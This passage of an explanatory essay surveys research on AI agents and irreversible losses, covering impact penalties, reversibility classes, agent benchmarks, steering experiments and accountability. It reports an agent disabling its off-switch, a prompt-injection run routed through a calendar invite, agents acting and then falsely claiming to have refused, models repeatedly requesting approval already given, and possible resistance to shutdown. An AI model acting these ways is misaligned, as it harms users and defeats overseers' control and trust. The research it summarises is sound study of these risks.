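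The penalty counts a gain in the agent's ability to pursue a goal, such as from 4 to 5, as well as a loss, such as from 10 to 9. Counting gains matters when the designers want to switch the agent off. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be unable to pursue any goal. Disabling the off-switch would preserve that ability, and a penalty on losses alone would allow it. Counting gains results in a large penalty for disabling the switch, because the agent ends up more able to pursue goals than if it had done nothing.

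The full method passed all five gridworld tests, which included leaving the off-switch alone and not bumping into a person. An agent with no penalty passed two, and relative reachability with the inaction baseline passed three. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five too if it used their baseline and also penalized gains, so most of the difference came from those choices. The full method needed as few as five random goals. But a version that learned by trial and error, without a model of the world, disabled the off-switch because it did not look far enough ahead to account for the shutdown.

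Neither method transfers easily to a company server. Krakovna and colleagues note that exact relative reachability, which compares all pairs of states, is impractical outside gridworlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a harder set of tests, called for more research before using either penalty in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reported that preserving an agent's ability to achieve a single random goal avoided many side effects on four of the SafeLife tasks.

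*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses the idea, but it allows any scoring function in place of the estimates of future reward and adjusts the weight of the penalty while the system runs. The method guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes, which is more useful for frequent small losses than for a loss that a company could suffer only once.

### Classifying actions by whether they can be undone

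For language-model agents, researchers have tried a more direct approach, which is to classify the tools. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, proposed five reversibility classes in November 2026:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
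| R2 | A further step, at a known and limited cost, makes up for the change | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without approval |

An action belongs in R1 only if the system has a complete record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Sending a message to an outsider is therefore R4 even if the sender can delete it afterwards. The program that assigns the classes uses fixed rules about each tool and its inputs, and puts any tool it doesn't recognise in R4.

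Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing an action works. In one test, an agent edited a file, a colleague then changed a different paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. Merging the versions kept the colleague's change, but when both had edited the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but also deleted a row that someone had added since.

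The classes of individual tools are less certain. The two researchers used AI to help draft classes for 536 tools. One of them then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings an AI had suggested. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Part of the disagreement was over whether to assume outsiders might see a change.

In July 2026, Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, proposed a severity scale for what an agent has already done. It runs from L0, no harm, to L6, a series of increasingly harmful actions. A reversible action that affects only the user is L2 and an irreversible one is L3. An action that reaches other people is L4, and one that gives someone new access is L5. (L1 is an attempt that a safeguard blocked.)

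He applied the scale to 410 test runs, most of them attacks in which a document or email contained hidden instructions for the agent. In one comparison, a filter removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending email. By the usual measure, the attacks' success rate on GPT-4o mini fell from 40% to zero. But in one of the 55 runs with the filter, the agent delivered the attacker's message by inviting the attacker to a calendar event. The usual measure counted only emails, so it missed this run, which was rated L4 on the severity scale.

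Neither scheme measures the size of a loss. Deleting a shopping list and deleting the only copy of a family's photographs are both L3. A calendar invitation to a stranger ranks higher, at L4, although the user can cancel it. Owiredu-Ashley notes that reversibility depends on the environment, so someone has to reclassify the tools for each new environment. Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes do not replace an assessment of severity. A designer needs to know both reversibility and severity, since the earlier calculation used the size of the loss as well as whether the file could be restored.

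### Acting first and refusing afterwards

A model might not need such labels if it could recognise when to hold back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differ by one detail. The agent should carry out the first task, but refuse or ask about the second because of a problem such as a missing instruction, a failed tool or two records that disagree. A model passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random passes at most 25% of pairs.

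Among 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5% of the pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. The average was 45.7%, and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. On average, the models got 80.6% of the tasks right when they should have acted, but only 59.1% when they should have held back. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, at 91.7% and 43.6%. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

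Half of the tasks asked the agent to change something, such as deleting a file, and half asked only for information. Models correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of those that asked only for information. If they gave weight to irreversibility, they would probably have held back more reliably in the tasks that involved a change. This evidence is indirect, because some of the changes were reversible and the study didn't vary reversibility by itself.

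When the agents should have held back, their runs ended in four ways:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Took no critical action, but did not refuse or ask | 17.8% |
| Went ahead without refusing | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

The last outcome is rare but particularly dangerous, because a user who reads the refusal has no reason to look for damage. GPT-5.1 ended this way in 10.1% of the tasks where it should not have made a change, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. They should have checked the new booking before cancelling the old one, and the check would have taken almost no effort. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the simulated account's low balance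 stopped them.

When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had shown the problem to the agent. Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model. Language models wrote the tasks, but three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each found at least 94% of them well designed. The researchers submitted the paper in May 2026, so it does not cover later models.

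### Judging an action unsafe and preferring it anyway

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) examines what happens inside a model in such cases. Chen, Zhao and colleagues gave three open models the same situations in two forms. In one, the model judged whether a proposed action should be allowed or blocked under a stated policy. In the other, it chose its next action from a list that included the forbidden one. In 60 situations held back for testing, Qwen3-32B correctly judged the action forbidden but still preferred it in 16, Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 35, and Gemma 3 27B did so in all 60.

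One possible explanation is that the model has lost the information by the time it chooses. To test this, the researchers trained a simple program to recognise forbidden actions from a model's internal state while it was judging, then applied the program to the state just before the model chose. Given one forbidden and one permitted case, the program ranked them correctly 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, against 50% for guessing. These figures are for each model's best layer, but they suggest that much of the information was still there.

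The researchers then found a change to a model's internal states that pushed its judgement strongly towards blocking, and applied it while the model was choosing an action. At the main strength they tested, this moved the model's preference at most 3.6% as far as a change derived from the action choice itself. Some difference was likely, because a change chosen to affect one measure will naturally affect it more than a change chosen for another, but this difference is very large.

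These models therefore represented the prohibition, but the representation had little influence on which actions they preferred. This may also explain the failures in Liu and colleagues' tests, though nobody has examined the larger commercial models this way. Chen and colleagues measured preferences from the probabilities the models gave to each action, and the models didn't carry out any of the actions.

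Writing the verdict "BLOCK" into the prompt shifted all three models strongly away from the forbidden action. A separate checker could supply that verdict as text, but ordinary code that refuses to run a blocked command doesn't depend on how the model responds to the verdict.

### Safeguards in the surroundings

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compares an instruction in the prompt with a checkpoint outside the agent. The checkpoint intercepts each tool call and tests whether the required details are present, whether the agent's assumptions about the current state hold, and whether the user has approved the action. A separate language model judges whether the user has approved, without seeing the agent's reasoning. The comparison used 120 hazardous situations, in which the agent should stop, and 24 safe ones, in which it should go ahead. For four of the seven models,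 the table gives the share of hazardous actions blocked, followed by the share of safe tasks completed.

| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

The written policy made every model safer, but GPT-4o completed only 1 of the 24 safe tasks with it, compared with 19 before, because it kept asking for approval that the user had already given. For all seven models, the checkpoint blocked more hazardous actions than the written policy did, and its results were more consistent. However, the researchers built the checkpoint and the situations around the same three kinds of gap, so the checkpoint would probably do less well against hazards they had not thought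 of.

Other safeguards need no language model and work whether or not the agent takes the loss into account. An access token without delete permission prevents the agent from deleting anything. A delay before deletion, like Railway's, gives people time to notice a mistake. A backup that the agent's token can't reach survives even if the agent wipes everything else.

How much a delay helps depends on whether anyone notices. In the earlier example with a 1% risk, suppose people spot 90% of mistaken deletions in time and spend 20 minutes restoring each file. The expected result of deleting without a check is then

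9.9 − 0.01 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5,000) = 4.72

This is better than −40.1 but worse than the 8.9 from checking first. If people notice only half of the mistakes, the result is −15.2, and the agent should leave the file alone unless it can check.

### The price of asking too often

The simplest safeguard is to ask a person to confirm each risky action, but this can produce many requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules for requiring approval to recordings of 1,209 ordinary runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without an interruption. Requiring approval only for the most serious actions would have reduced the requests to 1,087, but it would have caught 9 of 29 harmful actions in a set of recorded attacks, compared with all 29 under the full rules.

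Too many approval requests can also make each one less effective. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests for every real mistake, each request takes half a minute to answer, and the mistake would lose 5,000 minutes. Answering the requests takes 500 minutes. If the person reads them carefully and catches 80% of the mistakes, the requests save 4,000 minutes on average, but if the person has got used to clicking "yes" and catches 5%, they save 250 minutes, which is less than the time they take. Removing requests about easily reversed actions can therefore make people safer, if it leads them to read the others. Saving a copy before each change could in principle make more actions reversible, but in the recordings it would have removed only one of the 1,904 requests, because few of the actions were simple edits to private files.

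### What the surroundings cannot cover

A backup can restore a deleted customer list, but it can't reverse a disclosure, an injury or a death. Delaying deletion also conflicts with some legitimate needs. A company that has published a password by mistake wants it removed immediately, and a customer who asks a company to erase her medical records doesn't want them to survive in a backup. Even a complete recovery doesn't undo the harm that came before it, such as the Saturday the rental firms spent without their bookings.

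Permissions cover only the routes that somebody thought of. The filter that removed email did not block the calendar, and PocketOS's owner did not know what his token could do. A checkpoint that examines one action at a time can miss harm that comes from several steps that each look harmless. It also rarely detects whether a permitted action has the right content. If an agent is allowed to pay suppliers and the user has approved the payment, the checkpoint will let it through even if the agent copied the wrong account number.

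Safeguards that intercept actions also do nothing when the harm comes from failing to act. If an agent that monitors patients overnight doesn't raise an alarm, the safeguard has no command to delay or confirm. A designer can add a second alarm that goes off when a reading crosses a fixed limit, but the agent still has to recognise the emergencies that the limit misses.

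## Whether a system must have something to lose

Some philosophers think a machine needs more than safeguards such as backups and restricted access tokens before it can have serious responsibilities. In a 1979 article about whether computers could understand ordinary language, John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He argued that understanding a story often means seeing what the characters stand to lose, such as their self-respect, and that only a being that cares about its own life can see this. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) traces the remark to Martin Heidegger, who regarded care as the fundamental character of human life. Brian Cantwell Smith developed the idea in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*.

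### Reckoning and judgment

Smith calls what computers do "reckoning", which means manipulating representations such as numbers, words or database entries. Multiplying the chance of a tumour by the harm of missing it is reckoning. Smith argues that everything current neural networks do is also reckoning, however impressive the result.

Smith uses "judgment" to mean open-minded deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. A system with judgment treats the world as the authority and its own representations as fallible. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, Smith imagines seeing his coffee cup leap two inches into the air. He would doubt what he saw, suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk or that there was an earthquake, and try to correct the mistake. By contrast, a simple clean-up program that finds a customer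 database labelled "test data" deletes it without checking whether the label is correct.

Smith thinks a system will check itself against the world in this way only if it cares about being right, and that caring requires a risk to the system itself. "There have to be stakes, real-world threats to which the system is vulnerable," he writes. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Responsible judgment requires caring how things turn out.
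2. Caring requires being able to lose something.
3. Computers can lose nothing.
4. Therefore computers reckon but do not judge.

Smith did not think this had to be true of every possible machine. Schrier (2021) notes in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* that he objected only to current approaches. Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning in situations that need judgment, a fear the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. Mitchell agrees that today's chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake.

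### Whether judgment requires caring

On one view, a system does not need to have something to lose, as long as it responds correctly to other people's losses. A patient waiting for scan results wants the system to find any tumour, and to treat a missed tumour as seriously as it deserves. If it does both, the patient has little reason to mind that it has nothing resembling concern.

In 2007, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson argued that an ethical machine has to take people's suffering into account but needs no emotions of its own, and that emotions often lead people to act badly. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where each contributor replies separately, the Andersons accept that such machines lack the qualities that make people morally responsible. They think this is an advantage,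 because they don't want machines to be able to act unethically, and they want the blame to go to the people who design and build the machines.

In a later book, Haugeland predicted that no system would understand talk about people unless it shared their "ego involvement". *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) gives a similar reply to this claim, arguing that he had not ruled out understanding ego involvement without simulating the processes behind it. Even if a program had to simulate those processes, it could do so without any ego involvement of its own. For example, a program with no pride to hurt might still work out that a character in a story feels humiliated.

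Smith's best answer is that nobody can list in advance everything that matters. A child left in charge of a younger one might let a catastrophe happen and then protest that they had done everything they were told. This is why we leave children with adults. A person who cares about the outcome also looks for losses that the instructions don't mention. The PocketOS agent's rule about git commands was incomplete in the same way, since it did not mention storage volumes.

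This gives caring a practical function, but something else might be able to serve it. Current agents perform this function poorly. In the paired workplace tasks described earlier, models chose correctly in only 59% of the cases where they should have held back. Better training or a habit of checking might improve that figure without making the models care about anything.

People who can care also fail at this job. The operator in the Uber car in Tempe could care about a pedestrian and had a lot to lose, but she was looking at her phone. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, calls Smith's conception of judgment highly idealized. If people often fall short of it, a machine's inability to meet it doesn't show that a person would do the task better.

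A fair comparison between machines and people has to count harm as well as mistakes, because a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a person can still do more damage, like the tumour classifier that sent everybody home. If caring mainly prevents absurd and catastrophic mistakes, its value would show up in total harm rather than in accuracy. So, at least for losses common enough to count, we can measure whether a machine does worse than people without first deciding whether it cares.

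### Caring about losses one will never bear

People seem to care about losses they will never suffer themselves. A dying woman may change her will so that her brother can keep his house, even though she wouldn't be alive to see him lose it. Donors send money to help strangers whose deaths they would never hear about.

These people may be distressed to imagine the brother homeless, but avoiding that distress need not be their motive. Suppose a father has to choose between two outcomes. Either his daughter lives and he wrongly believes for the rest of his life that she is dead, or she dies and he wrongly believes that she is well. Most parents would choose to let her live, though it is much more painful for them. They care about the child, and their distress is a result of caring.

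A better defence of the premise comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who wrote in 1982 that a person who cares about something makes himself vulnerable to losses when it suffers. The father does have something to lose, his daughter. In this sense anyone who cares can lose something, but the vulnerability comes from the caring. A machine with a fragile body would have something to lose and might still not care about anyone else.

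Another possibility is that people must suffer losses of their own before they can recognise other people's. People born unable to feel pain provide a partial test. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer reported that such people judged others' pain from facial expressions about as well as anyone else did, but tended to underestimate the pain of an injury when they saw no expression and heard no cry. Feeling pain therefore seems to help people recognise some losses, but they can recognise many without it. These people had plenty of other things to lose, so the study can't show whether a being with nothing at stake could care.

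### Machines built to be vulnerable

A robot can already lose things, because its battery can run flat and its arm can break. If a stake is just something an actor can lose as a result of its actions, then the claim that computers have nothing to lose is false of robots. Haugeland and Smith would answer that the broken arm matters to the robot's owner, not to the robot. Several researchers have therefore proposed machines whose own condition would govern their behavior.

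In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots with a version of homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and so on within safe limits. The robots would be made of soft materials containing many sensors, so they could register threats to their bodies. Man and Damasio argued that such a machine might have an equivalent of feelings, which it could use to evaluate its behaviour. They suggested two rules for a well-behaved robot, to feel good and to feel empathy. They did not report a working machine.

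*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) explains why a description of a need is not enough. A language model can ignore or contradict a sentence in its prompt saying that its energy is low, whereas an empty battery limits what a robot can do next, whatever the robot's program represents.

In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and others argued that a machine which only predicts people's feelings is like a sociopath, who may recognise distress without being moved by it. They concluded that safe robots would need to be vulnerable themselves. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues try to show how caring for others could follow from this vulnerability.

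Christov-Moore and colleagues start with an agent that is part of its environment, so events can damage its sensors, its limbs or the program that chooses its actions. Some states are terminal, meaning the agent can never act again. To avoid these states for a long time, the agent needs to keep its options open. The researchers measure this by "empowerment", roughly how much the agent's actions can influence what happens later, which is zero in a terminal state. Other agents can add to or reduce its options, so it often gains by keeping those agents safe and able to act. Christov-Moore and colleagues also suggest that an agent may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself, and that experience of irreversible damage would make it cautious about drastic actions in general.

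By this argument, the agent has a reason to look after anyone who preserves its options, such as the technician who charges its battery. The reason is much weaker for a stranger whose photographs it is about to delete, because deleting them barely reduces what the agent can do. To protect the stranger, the agent would have to extend its concern beyond those who are useful to it. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that this can happen but do not show that it would. They propose simulations in which sensors wear out and energy runs low, but report no experiment of their own.

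In one relevant experiment, simulated agents each had to keep their internal variables within safe limits to survive. Some agents could only observe their partner's condition. For others, the partner's deviation from its safe level also counted as part of their own drive, and only these agents helped their partners.

In an invented example, an agent's distress is the square of the number of food portions it lacks. The agent lacks 1 portion and its partner lacks 5, so their distress is 1 and 25. The agent then finds a portion. If it eats the food, its own distress falls to 0 and its partner's stays at 25. If it gives the food to its partner, its own stays at 1 and its partner's falls to 16. An agent that counts only its own distress will eat. If the coupling makes it also count its partner's distress, multiplied by a weight w, the total is 25w for eating and 1 + 16w for giving, so it gives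 the food away when w is above 1/9.

The designers chose the weight w, which works like a decision cost. In this example, an agent with no hunger would give the food away for any w above zero, so the agent's own need is the only reason not to help. The experiment supports the idea that a loss has to count in what the system is trying to reduce, and that observing it is not enough. It does not show that the system itself has to be vulnerable.

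Christov-Moore and colleagues also describe an "agent-and-pet" simulation in which an agent tries to keep a wide variety of future states and actions available. The agent gave up some of its own freedom to let the pet move more, without a separate instruction to help. But this happened when the researchers included the pet's states among those the agent was trying to vary, so here too the pet's situation was part of the agent's goal.

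### Steering language models towards pain

A language model has no battery to protect, but it could have internal states that work like pain. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for such states in 25 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They published the study in September 2026 and revised it in October.

While a model reads a sentence, its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers wrote 200 sentences, half of which described pain in a broad sense that included injury, grief, humiliation and repeated failure. The rest described fear, anger, disgust, bad events, harmless bodily sensations or neutral facts. The researchers averaged the internal states for each half and subtracted the average for the other sentences from the average for pain. If each state had only two numbers,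 averages of (3, 1) for pain and (1, 1) for the other sentences would give a difference of (2, 0). They then removed the parts of this difference that matched the main ways the states varied among the sentences without pain. They call the result a pain direction.

When the researchers compared one pain sentence with one other sentence, the version of the direction used in most later tests ranked the pain sentence higher at least 93% of the time in every model. In tests on 420 short conversations, the direction was more active in all 25 models when the user insulted, rejected or manipulated the model than when the user described their own suffering. Fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern. The researchers measured the direction just before the model replied, so it might track the pain of whoever is about to speak and not the model's own.

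To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers steered models by adding it to the models' internal states as they processed text. After neutral prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, the steered models wrote about being worthless, unloved or a failure.

The main behavioural tests used three sizes of Qwen 2.5, first fine-tuned to stop replying that an AI feels no pain. Each model then had to choose between two buttons that existed only as descriptions in the prompt, so it could not delete anything. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose the destructive option without steering and when steered with equal strength towards pain, sadness or fear, or by random changes. "Weights" are the learned numbers that make up a model.

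| Destructive option / alternative | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos / do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights / do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete another model's weights / do nothing | 0% | 21% | 10% | 44% | 58% |
| Delete the user's photos / turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights / turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
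| Delete the user's photos / delete the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

The pain direction had the largest effect in every row, although sadness came fairly close when the alternative was to do nothing. In the 72-billion-parameter model, steering towards pain raised the rate of deleting photos instead of doing nothing from 0% to 51%, and steering towards sadness raised it to 54%. The 32-billion-parameter model answered factual questions as accurately as before and hardly ever chose to give the user a false answer, so the steering did not simply make it incompetent or bad in every way.

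Tagliabue and colleagues also tried 100 more random directions on four of these comparisons. In each, at most 5 of the 100 produced as many destructive choices as the pain direction. The pain direction stood out less when the destructive button was also described as relieving the model's pain. Across five such buttons, 22 of the 100 random directions matched or exceeded it.

The model did not seem to be seeking relief. When one button relieved its pain with no drawback and the other did nothing, it chose relief 56% of the time with pain steering and 86% without. When the button that deleted photos also promised relief, the steered model chose it less often, 55% of the time instead of 75%. The steered model also didn't clearly prefer to do harm. On 52% of the prompts, it named the harmful button both when asked which was better to press and when asked which was worse.

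These effects depended on how strongly the researchers steered. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first in the list. Without steering, the model made 560 choices in conversations where the user insulted or manipulated it, and it never chose the button that deleted photos. When the researchers removed the pain direction from the 25 models, 24 replied to hostile users much as before. The models had shown no distress that the removal could reduce, so this isn't strong evidence that the direction does nothing in ordinary use.

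It is therefore unclear what the direction represents. The researchers suggest that it might correspond to inescapable pain, which makes some animals stop trying to escape. They also accept that steering might make the model play a character in pain, or might overload its decision-making. They don't claim that the models felt anything.

The study also doesn't show that the models had a stake. A stake depends on the outcome of the actor's own action, but in most of the comparisons in the table, pressing either button left the steering on. The study does show that adding a representation related to pain can change a model's choices, and here it made the model less careful with the user's photos and its own weights. If the resulting state does work like pain, this is evidence against the idea that suffering alone would make a machine careful.

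In another study, which Tagliabue and colleagues cite, Berg and Kaiser found something closer to a stake. They steered models towards a general negative state and gave them a tool that ended it. The models used the tool and also avoided options the researchers had paired with the state. In saved runs of this test, a model removed the negative state on 21% to 35% of its turns, while in separate runs it removed the pain direction on only 2% to 5%. Even the higher figures are evidence about how the state works and not about feeling, because a thermostat also acts to end a state.

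### When one's own losses compete with other people's

A machine with something to lose might protect itself before it protected anyone else. Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that an agent motivated to persist might resist being shut down or corrected. They reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share some of our priorities. Neither reply has been tested on a capable system.

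Zare argued in September 2026 that having something to lose does not guarantee that a system's values will be compatible with ours. Zare thinks a system needs something to lose before its emotional states can really belong to it, but treats giving it good values as a separate problem. Rousse similarly argues that caring, in people, is morally neutral in itself, since drug cartels care about their operations just as much as the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières cares about its work.

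Suppose a rescue robot has a 20% chance of saving someone if it enters a burning building, and a 50% chance of being destroyed. If the life counts as 1,000 units and the robot as 100, going in has an expected benefit of 200 and an expected loss of 50, so the robot should go in. If the robot instead counts its own destruction as 500, the expected loss is 250 and it stays outside. The higher value makes the robot avoid a rescue it should attempt.

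A personal stake helps when the same event harms both the decision-maker and everyone else. An airline pilot who crashes the plane will probably die with the passengers, so even a selfish pilot has a strong reason to land safely. But an automated agent that deletes a company's database normally loses nothing itself. Giving it a battery to protect would not change that, because deleting the database would not affect the battery.

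Defensive medicine, which is care that doctors give or withhold to protect themselves from lawsuits, shows what can happen when the two kinds of loss only partly overlap. In the earlier pneumonia example, a missed case counted as 99 units of harm and an unneeded treatment as 1, which put the threshold for treatment at 1%. Suppose the doctor counts being sued over a missed case as another 99 units, and faces no lawsuit for an unneeded treatment. The threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 198), or about 0.5%. The doctor now treats a patient with a 0.7% risk, who by the original figures would be better off untreated.

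Fear of being sued can also make doctors avoid patients. If an operation would raise a patient's chance of survival from 50% to 60%, the patient should want it. A surgeon who expects blame for deaths after an operation, but not for deaths without one, has a reason to refuse to operate.

In 2005, David Studdert and colleagues published a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. Of these, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, and 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complex problems. Doctors who dislike malpractice law may exaggerate its effects, so we can't tell from this survey how much care really changed.

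Studies of actual care have found smaller effects. In 1996, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared elderly Americans with serious heart disease in states that had limited doctors' liability and in states that had not. Reforms that directly reduced the pressure on doctors lowered hospital spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. In 2019, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied US military hospitals, where active-duty personnel could not sue over negligent care but their families could. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

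Doctors who can't be sued still have consciences and reputations, so these studies compare a larger personal stake with a smaller one, not with none. They suggest that an extra stake can change decisions without making patients noticeably safer. The extra stake leaves the doctor's decision threshold unchanged only if it increases the weight the doctor gives to both kinds of error in the same proportion. Otherwise it moves the threshold away from the one that is best for the patient.

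## Who answers for the loss, and whether a sanction can change the system

A court can make a careless doctor pay damages, but a program owns nothing that a court could take. Many people conclude that programs should not make important decisions. They often quote a page, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course, which says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore "never make a management decision".

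Nobody can confirm where the page came from. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) dates its first known appearance online to a Twitter post of February 2017. Someone had reportedly found it among their father's work documents, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's archivist searched for the presentation several times without success. Branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived, so the page may be genuine, but there is no evidence that it was ever IBM's policy.

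The argument also relies on the unstated premise that whatever makes a management decision must itself be accountable for it. If it is enough for somebody to be accountable, a supermarket manager may let a program write the staff rota, as long as the manager answers for it when someone gets two shifts in a row. A defender of the maxim therefore has to show that a person can't properly answer for a decision a machine made.

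### What accountability includes

Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. These may include liability, which is a legal duty to pay for or repair a loss. Consequences may also make a similar loss less likely, because people fear them or because they force someone to work differently.

Giving reasons for a harm, paying for it and improving afterwards often happen separately. A driver's insurer may pay for a crash that the driver never explains. A hospital may tell a family exactly how a patient died but owe them nothing, and a company may dismiss a dangerous employee without telling the person he injured.

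A program can give reasons for what it did, but as with the PocketOS agent's confession, these may have no connection to what caused the act. It can't pay, but its developers can correct it, sometimes more thoroughly than anyone could correct a person.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that for some of the harm done by learning machines, nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

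1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that learns from experience may follow rules that its makers did not write and that neither they nor its operators can predict.
3. So neither the makers nor the operators are responsible for some of what it does.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. Therefore nobody is.

Matthias called this the responsibility gap. Most of today's language models don't update their weights while people use them, so they don't fit the second premise exactly. But their developers can't predict everything the models will do, which is enough for the argument.

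The usual reply rejects the first premise and holds that whoever deploys an unpredictable system accepts the risk. A man who keeps a tiger accepts a similar risk, because he knows that tigers bite even if he can't predict whom his will bite. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives a legal version. Courts ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. After so many published cases of agents exceeding their instructions, a company that deploys one ought to know that this can happen. The agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the foreseeable risk and can't excuse the company.

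A Canadian tribunal took a similar position in 2024, in *Moffatt v Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable" submission and held the airline responsible.

This reply justifies compensation better than it justifies blame. Suppose a hospital replaces a procedure that misses 10 tumours a year with a program that misses 5. One of those 5 is a tumour that any doctor would have spotted, and the patient dies. The hospital made the right choice and may have taken every reasonable precaution, so it is hard to say who deserves blame. But the hospital can still owe the family compensation, because it chose a method it knew would sometimes fail. Matthias's gap therefore remains as a gap in blame, which can also occur without machines, for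 example when a driver has an unforeseeable heart attack and crashes.

### Correcting the machine

Masley's *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* argues the opposite of the IBM maxim. He thinks people who quote the maxim really mean that nobody can socially punish a computer. But punishment, in his view, is only a means to better behaviour, and often a poor one. A company can record everything a self-driving car does, take the car off the road and rewrite its software. If a few copies of a chatbot give dangerous advice, the company can replace them all, whereas it would be monstrous to do the equivalent to employees.

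Masley's example is a driverless Waymo taxi that ran over a cat in San Francisco. He estimates that human drivers hit 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, though he gives no source. Many of those drivers speed away before anyone can read the number plate, while a Waymo car has the company's name on its side.

Masley is right that a machine can be easier to correct than a person, but somebody has to want to correct it. The Australian government could have changed Robodebt's calculation at any time during the scheme, but took years to do so. Corrections to a language model are also less precise than the neurosurgery he compares them to. In the *UtilityBench* tests, GPT-5.6 Sol gave more correct answers than GPT-5, but it also answered nearly twice as many questions that had no answer.

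A correction by the owner also gives the victim nothing. Suppose a program wrongly refuses a woman's disability benefit, and that night its developer finds the fault and quietly fixes it. Later applicants will get the right decision, but she still has no money and doesn't know why. Masley could reply that punishing the program wouldn't help her either. It would help her if the agency had to explain its decision and reverse it. Masley accepts that nobody should use computers to dodge accountability, and his argument is compatible with such a requirement. It shows that we need not be able to punish the machine, but it doesn't settle what the machine's owner owes to the people it harms.

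### Sanctions on the agent itself

Some legal scholars want the law to act on agents directly as well as on their owners. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) compare an agent with a Wal-Mart employee who is planning a murder. Wal-Mart can't watch every employee all the time, but the employee knows the plan and can choose not to carry it out, so the law needs a way to influence the employee as well as the company. They argue that the same is true of agents, because people delegate work to agents to avoid checking every decision.

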